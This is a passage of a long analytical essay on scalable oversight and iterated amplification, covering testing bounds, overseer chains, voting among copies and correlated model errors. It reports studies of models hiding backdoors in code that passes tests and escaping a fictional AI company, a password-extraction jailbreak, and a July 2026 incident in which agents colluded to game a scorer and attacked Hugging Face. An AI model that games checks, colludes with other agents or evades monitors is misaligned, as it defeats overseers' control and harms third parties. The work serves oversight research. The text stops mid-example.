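Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different objection, which he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem, in a 2018 critique of Christiano's proposal. Suppose X is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily test it by running it on scrambled cubes and counting its moves, then use the result as a training score. If the program also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals, it still gets a perfect score because it solves every cube just as quickly.

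The developers wanted a program that would solve the cube and do nothing else. They can add a test for phone signals once somebody has thought of them, but the list of possible side effects is endless. The simple score is enough for a team that needs the cube solved and does not mind what else the program does, but ensuring that the program does nothing else is a much harder problem. Yudkowsky thought that difficulties of this kind could plausibly add two years to the development of a safe system.

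A corrupted subagent can return a cost estimate that is accurate to the euro, together with a remark that makes its parent less careful with the next answer. A checker that compares the estimate with real construction costs will give it a high score.

Whether imitation avoids the problem depends on how the copy differs from the person. A perfect copy of a person's behaviour has the properties of that behaviour and no others, and Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach. If an imperfect copy behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, there is little to worry about. But if all we know is that a human judge can't tell the copy from a person, it could have any extra property that the judge can't detect.

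Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation and said he didn't plan to. He described the danger slightly differently: training for X selects only for X, but may produce a model that pursues Y and whose actions serve both. His answer combines informed oversight, which looks at how the model arrived at its output, with a separate search for situations in which the model would behave badly. He wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either informed oversight or reliability proved impossible. The two men therefore largely agree that output tests are not enough, but disagree about how hard the remedy is.

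One of the oversight games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is an experimental version of the Rubik's Cube program. A language model alters a working program so that it still passes all of its original tests but fails on one input the model has chosen. The tests catch none of these backdoors, by construction, but a second model that reads the code does much better. Even the strongest attackers got past the weakest readers barely half the time.

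This is encouraging, but the code was short and people often found the backdoors obvious. The reader could also look at the program itself, whereas distillation produces neural network weights, which nobody can read in the same way.

### What a clean test record proves

If a tester asks n randomly chosen questions and the true failure rate is p, the chance that every answer is sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Even after a thousand sound answers, the tester cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3% at that confidence level.

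A 0.3% rate of bad answers may be fine for a single model that answers emails. In a tree of 111 agents, it allows an average of one bad answer every three runs. In the HCH tree with 1.1 billion agents, it allows 3.3 million bad answers in a single run. To be confident that this tree averages fewer than one bad answer per run, a tester would need about 3.3 billion clean tests, three times the number of agents.

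Good checks inside the tree make the problem far more manageable when combined with tests of single agents, though neither gets very far alone. If parents catch nine in ten bad answers, about 10e bad contributions reach the final answer of the large tree, where e is the failure rate of one agent. Three thousand tests of single agents with no failures would then bound the expected number of bad contributions at 0.01.

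But the 3/n bound holds only if the tester recognises every failure. If the tester catches only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to 3/(dn). For a checker like those of Jin and colleagues, which caught 29% of wrong answers, that is about 10/n. If the tester never recognises some kind of failure, a clean record gives no evidence about how often that kind occurs, however long the record is.

Another problem is that the bound holds for questions drawn in the same way as the test questions, while amplification moves on to harder ones in every round. Christiano accepted a critic's point that someone who trains a safeguard in one round can't sample the questions that will come up several rounds later, because nobody knows yet what they will be. The scheme therefore needs a guarantee for questions that nobody can sample, which he called "clearly pretty hard", though significantly easier than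 the full problem. He hopes that splitting an unfamiliar question often enough will turn it into familiar ones.

Corruption makes the mismatch worse. A phrase that corrupts its readers may appear in one document in a billion until an attacker learns about it, after which it can appear in every document the attacker writes. KataGo would have done very well in a test of games against strong human players. A model with a learned fault may also behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, in which case the 3/n bound applies only to its behavior when those signs are present.

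### Yudkowsky's millions of samples

Yudkowsky tried to work out what it would take to expose a model that hides its faults well. He considered a scheme Christiano had once described to him, in which developers train a million different models to predict what a person would write, with enough variety that at least one of them is faithful. Where the predictions differ, the developers ask the actual person and drop the models that predicted badly.

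Suppose the composed system exchanges a quadrillion messages (10¹⁵), and a billion fake ones (10⁹) would be enough to corrupt its output. An unfaithful predictor then needs to fake only one message in a million. To do so, it lowers the probability it gives each genuine message by one part in a million, so each real message the tester obtains from the person provides almost no evidence that the predictor is unfaithful.

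After n real messages, the odds that this predictor is the faithful one shrink by a factor of

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

A million messages reduce the odds to about 37% of what they were, and seven million reduce them to about a thousandth. Yudkowsky doubles the seven million to 14 million because the tester also has to overcome the advantage that some predictors gain by luck. In a pool of a million predictors, many can bet on things like coin flips, and about a thousand of them will gain a thousandfold advantage this way.

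Each message in this scheme takes a person a day of thinking, so 14 million of them would take about 38,000 years of work. Yudkowsky tentatively thought each bad predictor would require this much. The estimate is plausible in size, because the simpler rule for clean tests gives a similar number. Someone would have to read three million of a predictor's own messages, and recognise any fake on sight, to rule out fakes at a rate above one in a million.

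Christiano replied that a constant number of samples per bad predictor would probably suffice under plausible assumptions. He did not derive this, and called it a tricky maths problem of the kind that people are good at solving. Computers could perhaps do most of the work by generating huge numbers of messages from each predictor and showing the person only the few to which the other predictors assign almost no probability. That would save a lot of human time, but the person would still have to recognise a fake. Yudkowsky noted that he might, after five more minutes of thought, see a way to use fewer samples by training a second network to tell real messages from generated ones.

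Christiano had separate doubts about large ensembles. Running a million predictors takes a million times as much computation, and he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly rule out the approach. A single model could perhaps represent the ensemble implicitly, but he had become pessimistic about this too, partly because a million predictors might not be enough. By then he had more hope for verification and methods that examine the model's internals.

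The 14 million samples are therefore mainly a problem for a method that Christiano had mostly given up. But the same arithmetic applies to any method that compares a model's outputs with a person's. If the model cheats rarely and spreads its cheating evenly, each comparison reveals very little.

### Looking from the top of the tree

If the overseer does notice a fault in the transit plan, and the fault recurs when the tree runs again, the overseer has to find its source. Research on failed agent teams suggests that this is difficult.

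Papers differ on how to define the step responsible for a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If a corrupted subagent returns a false cost estimate and its parent accepts it when it could have caught the error, the subagent is to blame under the first definition, but the parent may be to blame under the second, because the team could still have recovered until the parent accepted the estimate. An overseer who wants to find corrupted subagents should use the first definition, while one who wants to improve the checks may find the second more useful.

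Several groups have tested how well software can find the step responsible for a failure in Who&When, a collection of logs from failed runs. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method was markedly worse at identifying the responsible step than at identifying the responsible agent. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports tests with a small Qwen model in which most guesses were within five steps of the correct one for software-assembled teams, but many were off by more than 30 steps for hand-designed teams.

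*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to long logs full of redundant and noisy text. Zhu's small specialised program found the faulty step more often than language models that read the whole log, so there is probably room for improvement. But all of these methods are given the complete log and told that the run failed, while a judge who sees only the final answer has neither advantage. The errors in these logs were also accidental. A dishonest agent could produce an obfuscated argument, in which the flaw is spread over so many steps that nobody can find it.

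Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, give a more formal version of the problem. For example, someone might ask a model what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study, and the model names a conclusion. The same text could appear whether the study exists or the model made it up. If the judge lacks the resources to look up the study, it has to treat the two cases alike, and a model that learns from the judge's rewards can't learn to tell them apart either.

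Adding more judges on top doesn't help if each sees only the text that the one below passes to it. Once two cases look identical at some level, they look identical at every level above it. If each parent summarises ten answers, a sound tree and a corrupted one can easily produce the same summary.

An amplification overseer can get around this problem by asking for the answers lower in the tree. Mason and Anand's result applies only where the decisive check takes too much work. In the tree of 111 agents, reading one path from top to bottom takes only three answers. But if one agent at the bottom is corrupted, a random path has a 1% chance of reaching it, so the overseer needs some clue about where to look.

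An overseer can't rely on subagents' reported confidence to decide which ones to check. In four families of open models, Mason and Anand found that reported confidence was higher for fabrications than for correct answers. In a random pair of one correct and one false answer, the correct one had the higher confidence only about 28% to 36% of the time. An overseer who checked the least confident subagents first would do worse than one who checked at random.

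*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends recording where each piece of evidence came from and replaying runs under matched conditions. Both would help trace a fault within one round, but not after distillation.

### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to put numbers on oversight that passes from model to model. In their games, a Guard tries to prevent something and a Houdini, usually the more capable of the two, tries to get away with it. They had 14 language models play against each other in most pairings and fitted Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, to the results. If G is the Guard's score in a game and H the Houdini's, the Guard wins with probability

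1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal scores this is 50%. A Guard that is 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time.

Engels and colleagues also took a general ability score for each model from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. For the chains, they assume that all models are on the rising part, which they fit with a straight line.

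A chain starts with a trusted Guard that oversees a somewhat stronger Houdini. If the Guard wins, the stronger model counts as trusted and becomes the next Guard. The oversight succeeds only if every Guard wins, so the probabilities multiply. Adding steps makes each game easier for the Guard but increases the number of games that must be won. For example, four steps with an 85% chance of success each give a 52% chance overall. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each type of game, and then the chance of success when the final model is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

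| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | win over a judge as one of two opposing debaters | the judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | stay hidden among five villagers and eliminate them | the villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | hide a fault in a program that passes its tests | the attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | escape from a fictional AI company within five simulated months | the monitor | 9.4% |

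The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time. Oversight in all four games is therefore far less reliable than one would want for a dangerous system. Engels and colleagues conclude that good oversight needs a task where the Guard has a head start and gains more from ability than the Houdini does. In such games, extra steps can in some cases raise the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. Where the Houdini has the advantage, a single step is usually best.

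There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. A gap of 400 points is larger than any in the experiments, where the models' general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and today's models are much stronger. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were prompted to. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, whereas a real chain could compound or dampen errors.

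Amplification also has a more favourable set-up. Christiano wants each overseer to be much stronger than the model it checks, while Engels and colleagues study Guards that are weaker than the Houdinis. Engels and colleagues' formula still helps estimate how much stronger the overseer would have to be. If each overseer has a lead of 400 points in the relevant game, ten rounds in a row succeed 39% of the time, and a lead of 800 points raises this to about 90%.

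Work from 2026 adds to these findings without repeating the experiment. In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced working backdoors more often but hid them no better than weaker models did. Rajput and colleagues found that honest mistakes, by contrast, became harder to spot as the model improved. If deliberate faults come to follow the same pattern, the estimates for Backdoor Code are too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a safeguard at deployment, with formal guarantees, for systems that act over many steps, and describes this approach as complementary to that of Engels and colleagues.

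The other point concerns the first link of the chain, which in practice is a person. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people judged an AI system's answers and did their own research online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when these were wrong. The two simple oversight protocols showed no overall advantage, though Recchia and colleagues stress that this implies little about more elaborate ones. A person who grows more certain of a wrong answer by checking it is a weaker starting point than the one Engels and colleagues use, a Guard that is trusted and no worse than its fitted score.

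### What output checks do achieve

Ordinary tests are very good at removing frequent faults. A fault that appears in 5% of answers has less than a 1% chance of staying hidden through a hundred tests, if the tester can recognise it. Developers who test thoroughly therefore mainly need to worry about faults that are rare, well disguised or triggered by inputs they didn't think of.

Checks work best when checking is much easier than answering, as it is for many programs and equations, and other questions can sometimes be made easier to check. Jin and colleagues documented how poorly the six models judged their own answers, then designed a better check that uses the same models. The model first produces a rival answer and identifies a visible detail that would decide between the two. A fresh copy that has seen neither answer then describes that detail, and the description is used to choose between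 them. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also kept the answer hidden. In an earlier trial of the idea, the check caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the correctly accepted ones.

*VeriHarness* (2026) gives similar reasons why a model can usefully check its own work. Comparing several attempts at a task exposes disagreements that a single attempt would not reveal, and a checker can focus on one claim and look up a source that wasn't consulted in the first attempt. If all the attempts make the same mistaken claim and nobody examines it, the error remains. Models can also learn to check better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, and they became good at judging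 another model's solutions too.

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a user accepts a model's claim only because of the checks it has passed, and each check has a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance were one half and the checks were independent, a false claim would have less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten. This guarantee holds however eloquent the model is, but checks that provide it are hard to find for a ridership forecast.

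It also matters whether the results feed back into training, where a model can learn to exploit its checker. For example, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, study a defence that uses a lie detector to flag suspicious responses while training data is being labelled. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a check that developers run once, at the end, is much harder to exploit, because the model may know only roughly what the check involves and cannot practise against it. But this protection weakens if developers change the settings and retrain each time a model fails, because they will eventually get a model that passes, which the check itself helped to select.

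## How far does running several copies and voting help?

Repeating a calculation three times and taking the majority answer takes three times the computation but makes a random error much rarer. Reliability amplification, which Christiano proposed in 2016, does something similar with agents. It targets chance failures, where each copy has a small probability e of behaving like an adversary, whatever question it receives.

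Three copies of the agent discuss each decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of. The group takes the proposal with the most votes and breaks ties at random.

Suppose three copies have to recommend a tram route. If all three are sound, they will recommend a good one. If two or three are corrupted, the group fails, but this hardly ever happens when e is small. Most of the danger comes from groups with one corrupted copy, which occur with probability almost 3e. If such a group picked a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, so voting groups would fail about as often as single copies. Voting therefore helps only if the two sound copies recognise good proposals more often than chance.

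### The best case

In the best case, two sound copies always agree and outvote a corrupted one, so the group fails only if at least two copies do. Exactly two fail with probability 3e²(1 − e) and all three with probability e³, which adds up to

3e² − 2e³.

When e is 1%, this is about 0.03%.

An overseer who splits each question into ten subquestions can use this vote in two places. Three copies can answer each subquestion and vote on the subanswer, or the whole system can run three times with a vote only on the final answer. Both options use thirty copies per question. The table shows how often the composed system fails, under the same assumptions as Christiano's earlier example of ten decisions.

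| Where the copies vote | Single copy at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| On the final answer only | 1% | 2.6% | 13% |
| On every subanswer | 1% | 0.30% | 0.027% |

Voting only on the final answer doesn't help enough, because each of the three final answers has already had ten chances to go wrong. The vote reduces the failure rate from 9.6% to 2.6%, which is still worse than the original 1%. For the failure rate to fall from round to round, the first agent has to fail less than about 0.35% of the time with a vote only on the final answer, or less than about 3.5% of the time with a vote on every subanswer.

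### What the sound copies have to be able to do

In practice, sound copies will sometimes back the wrong proposal. Let q be the chance that the bad proposal wins in a group with one corrupted copy. For small e, the group fails with probability about 3qe. With ten subquestions, the failure rate falls only if 30q is below 1, so the sound copies have to defeat the bad proposal at least about 97% of the time.

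They can also do this in stages. If q is 10%, one vote reduces the failure rate to 0.3e, and a second vote among three such groups reduces it to 0.09e. That is just enough to offset a ten-way split, but it takes nine copies per subquestion, and the calculation assumes that the second vote reduces the failure rate by the same factor as the first.

Christiano gives an example in which an agent picks at random from a hundred possible answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. The bad answer is as common as each of the good ones, so if the copies with good answers can't agree with one another, no vote can identify the bad one or bring the failure rate below 1%. Approval voting may help because a copy that would have put the tram line on the north bank can still approve a good plan for the south bank. If three copies each proposed a different plan, counting identical answers wouldn't favor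 any of them.

The copies also need roughly equal abilities. If one member of the group is a malicious superintelligence and the others are friendly humans, the superintelligence will probably get its way. It can do this even if its own proposal loses. For example, two sound copies may suggest different tram routes, one of which has a flaw that neither has noticed, and the corrupted copy can vote for that route. The others can counteract this by choosing the better route if the corrupted copy is no cleverer than they are, but a much cleverer copy can pick flaws too subtle for them to see.

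Long plans cause another difficulty. Three sound copies may each have a good plan for the tram network but propose different first steps. Once the group takes one copy's first step, it depends on that copy for the rest of the plan. If that copy later fails, the other two can't continue its plan. Christiano therefore required the copies to develop a shared version of the plan and of any private notes, so that any of them can carry on. He thought it would also be enough for two copies to share a plan if the third could judge between them when one failed.

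Finally, copies that debate have less time to think, because each has to criticise the others' proposals and defend its own as well as work out an answer. Christiano wasn't sure whether the group could make up for this.

### Can reliability keep up with capability?

Voting therefore makes the agents more reliable but somewhat less capable, and splitting questions has the opposite effect. The scheme needs to combine the two so that the agents end up both more reliable and more capable than they were at the start.

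Suppose one step of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and costs an amount Δ of capability. One step of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and adds Δ′ of capability. Undoing the damage from one such step takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting, which cost Δ × log R′ / log R in capability. If this cost is smaller than Δ′, both can improve. Christiano writes the condition as

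Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For a ten-way split, R′ is about 10. If a bad proposal beats two sound copies 10% of the time, R is about 3.3, and each split needs 1.9 rounds of voting to offset it. The split must then add at least 1.9 times as much capability as one round of voting takes away. In the best case, with e at 1%, R is about 34 and two-thirds of a round per split is enough.

In the best case, R is about 1/(3e), so voting works better as the agents become more reliable. Christiano concluded that, in that case, a sufficiently reliable first agent was almost guaranteed to work. When voting only removes a fixed share of the failures, he considered the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". Even then, the failure rate can't fall indefinitely, because the person and the training process also make mistakes. The combined procedure also has to be efficient enough to supply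 rewards during training. The condition is hard to test because capability has no agreed unit.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive recent result for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which a system called MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

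A fresh copy of the model handles each move. It receives the solution strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the position that results from it. At each step, copies keep answering until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a copy is right with probability p, and all wrong copies give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

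pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For example, if a copy is wrong once in a thousand steps and the required lead k is 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion steps. Over a million steps, the chance of any mistake is then about 0.1%, whereas a single copy at each step would make about a thousand mistakes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

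The formula requires p to be above one half, because voting strengthens whichever answer is more common. An answer that leads by ten votes is right 98% of the time at p = 0.6 but only 2% of the time at p = 0.4.

The puzzle meets most of Christiano's conditions almost automatically. Each step has one correct move, so sound copies agree without discussion. They need to share only the positions of the disks, and they all use the same strategy. A transit plan has none of these advantages. The copies in this experiment could also make mistakes, but none was trying to mislead the others.

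Errors were not fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps at most, but they found many more when the system accepted very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. The final system discarded both kinds because they are often signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Discarding them removed some of the shared errors.

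One step needed 18 votes. The prompt lists each peg's bottom disk first, and in the published samples, two wrong copies mistook one peg's bottom disk for its top disk. They made the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions. The system only counts exact matches, so it treated this shared mistake as two separate answers, which presumably made it easier for the correct answer to win.

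Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version closer to amplification, in which the agents decide how to split the problem. Some agents propose ways to divide a multiplication into simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the system then votes on how to combine the results. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached about 95% for six-digit numbers. This is a good sign for voting on the splits, although multiplication still has a single correct answer.

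MAKER's copies never talk to each other, while Christiano's talk before they vote. Discussion can help sound copies recognise a good proposal, but it also lets a corrupted copy try to persuade them. If discussion pushes q above one third, the group does worse than a single copy. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER's voting as random redundancy, which structurally fits the paper's theory. The paper leaves debate between language models outside that theory, because the models' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

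### Checkers that approve or reject

A system can also use copies to judge another copy's answer. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) tests a procedure in which a model proposes an answer and n checkers independently approve or reject it. If fewer than k approve, the model writes a new answer and the checkers vote again.

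In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a plausible wrong answer. The model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, a customer-service bot based on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret, but a particular message got it to reveal the password in 11 of 50 trials. Watts and Sokol used six checkers and required four approvals. Among a thousand accepted answers in each test, the failure rate was 15.6% in the first, down from 62%, and 3.2% in the second, down from 22%.

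The first test needed 2,405 attempts to get 1,000 accepted answers, and each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In the second test, the checkers rejected 137 responses, only one of them wrongly.

This procedure avoids the problem in Christiano's example of 99 good answers, because the good answers can all be different. The checkers only have to approve good answers more often than bad ones. In the mathematics test, they approved 73% of the good answers and 21% of the bad ones, which was enough to cut failures by three-quarters.

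Watts and Sokol estimate that more checkers could reduce failures to one in a trillion, at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer in the first test and 160 times in the second. They extrapolated these figures from a few dozen sample answers per task. The figures also depend on the checkers approving some safe answer more often than any unsafe one, which is hard to verify. If the checkers approve an unsafe answer more often than any safe one, stricter checking favours the unsafe answer.

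For example, suppose 1% of proposals are corrupted, and each checker approves 98% of corrupted proposals and 95% of sound ones. If a hundred checkers all have to approve, about 18% of the accepted answers are corrupted. With two hundred checkers, about 84% are. Sound answers rarely get unanimous approval, so the system keeps generating new proposals until a corrupted one gets through.

The experiments already show a mild version of this effect. In the mathematics test, a simple estimate that treats all bad answers as equally convincing implied that a tenfold reduction in failures would add 3.8 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Allowing some bad answers to be more convincing than others raised this to 9.9 times. A subagent trained to produce convincing bad answers would raise it further.

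The mathematics checkers also had the advantage of receiving the problem and the final answer but not the user's misleading objection, which had corrupted the first model. In the password test, the checkers did receive the attack, but it was written to make a bot reveal a password, not to make a checker approve the result.

### When copies fail together

All the calculations for reliability amplification assume that failures are independent of one another and of the question. Failures that depend on the question fall under security amplification. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that reliability amplification makes failure more likely on any question that the agent usually gets wrong.

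How much voting helps depends on how failures are spread across questions. Suppose each copy has an average failure rate of 1%, and copies fail independently on any given question. If every question carries the same 1% risk, a majority vote among three copies reduces the rate to 0.03%. If all copies always fail on the same 1% of questions and never on the rest, the vote leaves the rate at 1%. If each copy fails 80% of the time on the same 1.25% of questions and never on the rest, the vote raises the rate to 1.12%.

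A persuasive argument in a planning document produces this kind of failure. If it has a 90% chance of convincing each copy, a majority of ten copies that read it will be wrong 99.8% of the time. The vote will look like strong evidence because nearly all the copies agree.

Failures that are only partly shared also limit what voting can do. Suppose that in a share s of the cases where one copy fails, all the others fail too, and that the remaining failures are independent. A vote among three copies then fails with a probability of about

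se + 3(1 − s)²e².

Adding more copies shrinks the second term but leaves the first, se, unchanged. With a ten-way split, the first term alone contributes 10se to the next round's failure rate, so the rate can fall only if s is below a tenth. When s is 10% and e is 1%, the composed system fails about 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.30% if failures were independent.

Rewording the question may reduce s a little. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt or adding noise to it, so that no single wording can mislead every copy. This could have helped with the Hanoi step that needed 18 votes. It will help less against an argument that persuades through its content, because a good paraphrase preserves that content.

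### Do different models fail independently?

An overseer could also use a different model for each vote, but most of the available evidence is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

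Scattered wrong answers seldom win a vote. If one of three models is right and the other two choose different wrong answers, the vote is tied, but if the other two choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins.

Choosing models from different developers helped only slightly. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors and a shared base architecture with about 8, so most of the agreement remained even when models shared neither. Some models from different developers may also have more in common than is publicly known. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a direct link between the models.

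The same study simulated companies that use language models to screen job applicants. Each company picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies had chosen applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With language models, around 20% received none. This shows that different models' judgments can be far from independent, although some of the agreement is legitimate, since several models may correctly judge that an applicant doesn't fit the job.

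*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a more careful measure of similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if they were independent, so raw agreement overstates how alike they are. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the largest possible excess over chance. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of one is the maximum. The finding that errors become more alike as models become more capable comes from scoring 130 models this way, and it held even though the paper compared only models from different developers.

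Judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others, and the correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. After controlling for the accuracy of the judged models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A jury of similar models may therefore favour a wrong answer because its members would have made the same mistake. It can also vote down a correct answer from a better model, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found when judges assessed models more accurate than themselves.

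Both studies measured similarity mainly on multiple-choice questions, where a model can only be wrong in a few ways. Neither tested deliberate attempts to mislead several models at once. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also shows only a correlation between similarity and judging, since there is no simple way to make a model less similar without changing its abilities.

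These agreement rates can't be used directly as s because they only cover questions that both models got wrong. The average error correlation of 0.21 between model judges, mentioned in the previous section, is more useful. If three voters each fail 1% of the time and every pair has that correlation, a majority fails between 0.2% and 0.65% of the time, depending on how often all three fail together. After a ten-way split, the composed system fails between about 2% and 6% of the time. Voting among different models would still be far better than no voting, but it wouldn't fully offset the failures added by splitting. The correlation may well be lower for rare chance failures than for the difficult questions researchers usually measure it on.

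### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, many instances of OpenAI's models went wrong together during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

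About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. They joined because they thought it would help the shared project and because they tended to help their peers.

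A vote would not have stopped agents in that situation. If each is 90% likely to join, at least two of three will vote to join 97% of the time. These figures apply only to agents that had already found the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent gave out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, either directly or through other agents. Votes from agents that have all taken instructions from the same source are worth much less than the same number of independent votes.

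Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that misalignment that appears only in particular situations can be highly correlated across instances. If an agent with no general harmful goal misbehaves in one situation, other instances in that situation are likely to do the same. He describes two ways this can happen. Agents can pass an idea or behaviour to one another, or something in a shared environment, such as a code repository, can affect each of them separately. Both can happen in an amplification tree, since its subagents exchange messages and often work from the same documents.

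It is unclear how much the agents in July influenced one another. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been unusually easy to persuade. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models whose refusals to help with cyberattacks had been weakened. The incident is therefore better evidence that many instances can fail together than of how often they will.

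The models' training may be part of the cause. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work as subagents under a coordinating agent played an important role in making them defer to others. An amplification scheme also needs subagents that cooperate with the agent above them. If training them to do so makes them defer too readily, voting can't remove that learned fault.

Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. But he warns that adding another model as a grader won't solve the problem if bad behaviour still earns high rewards, because training then pushes agents to hide it or even to collude. The investigation couldn't keep its monitor fully separate. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because they didn't have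 time to read the material by hand. They noticed no specific cases of Sol lying in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, attributes roughly 5% of the agents' activity to Sol and most of the rest to an internal OpenAI model, so the investigators were mainly using one OpenAI model to examine another.

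## Can questions be split so finely that no subagent meets a harmful input?

Voting can't protect a group of copies from a passage that corrupts every copy that reads it. Security amplification is meant to organise the work so that no copy has to read the whole passage.

The aim is to take an agent that runs for a second and use many copies of it to build a system that runs for a day and is much harder to attack. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent fail to do even roughly what people want. The share of bad inputs is a less useful measure, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

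Each round has to multiply the difficulty, not just add to it. Suppose an attacker needs one day to find a passage that fools a single copy. After 20 rounds, the attacker needs about 2,900 years if each round doubles that time, but three weeks if each round adds a day.

The method needs a starting agent that is already fairly secure. Christiano thinks people qualify, since other people can't reliably exploit them. A model that learns to imitate a person also inherits that person's weaknesses to inputs that cause bad behavior. Security amplification is supposed to remove these inherited weaknesses, but it does not remove the ones that the training process introduces.

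### Reading a sentence that nobody sees whole

In meta-execution, agents exchange messages that contain text and pointers. A pointer stands for another message or agent, and an agent can mention a pointer without opening it. At each step an agent can open a pointer, start a new agent, send a message to an agent and read the reply, or finish by giving its answer.

Suppose the planning document contains the sentence "The tram crosses two rivers". The agents could work out its meaning like this:

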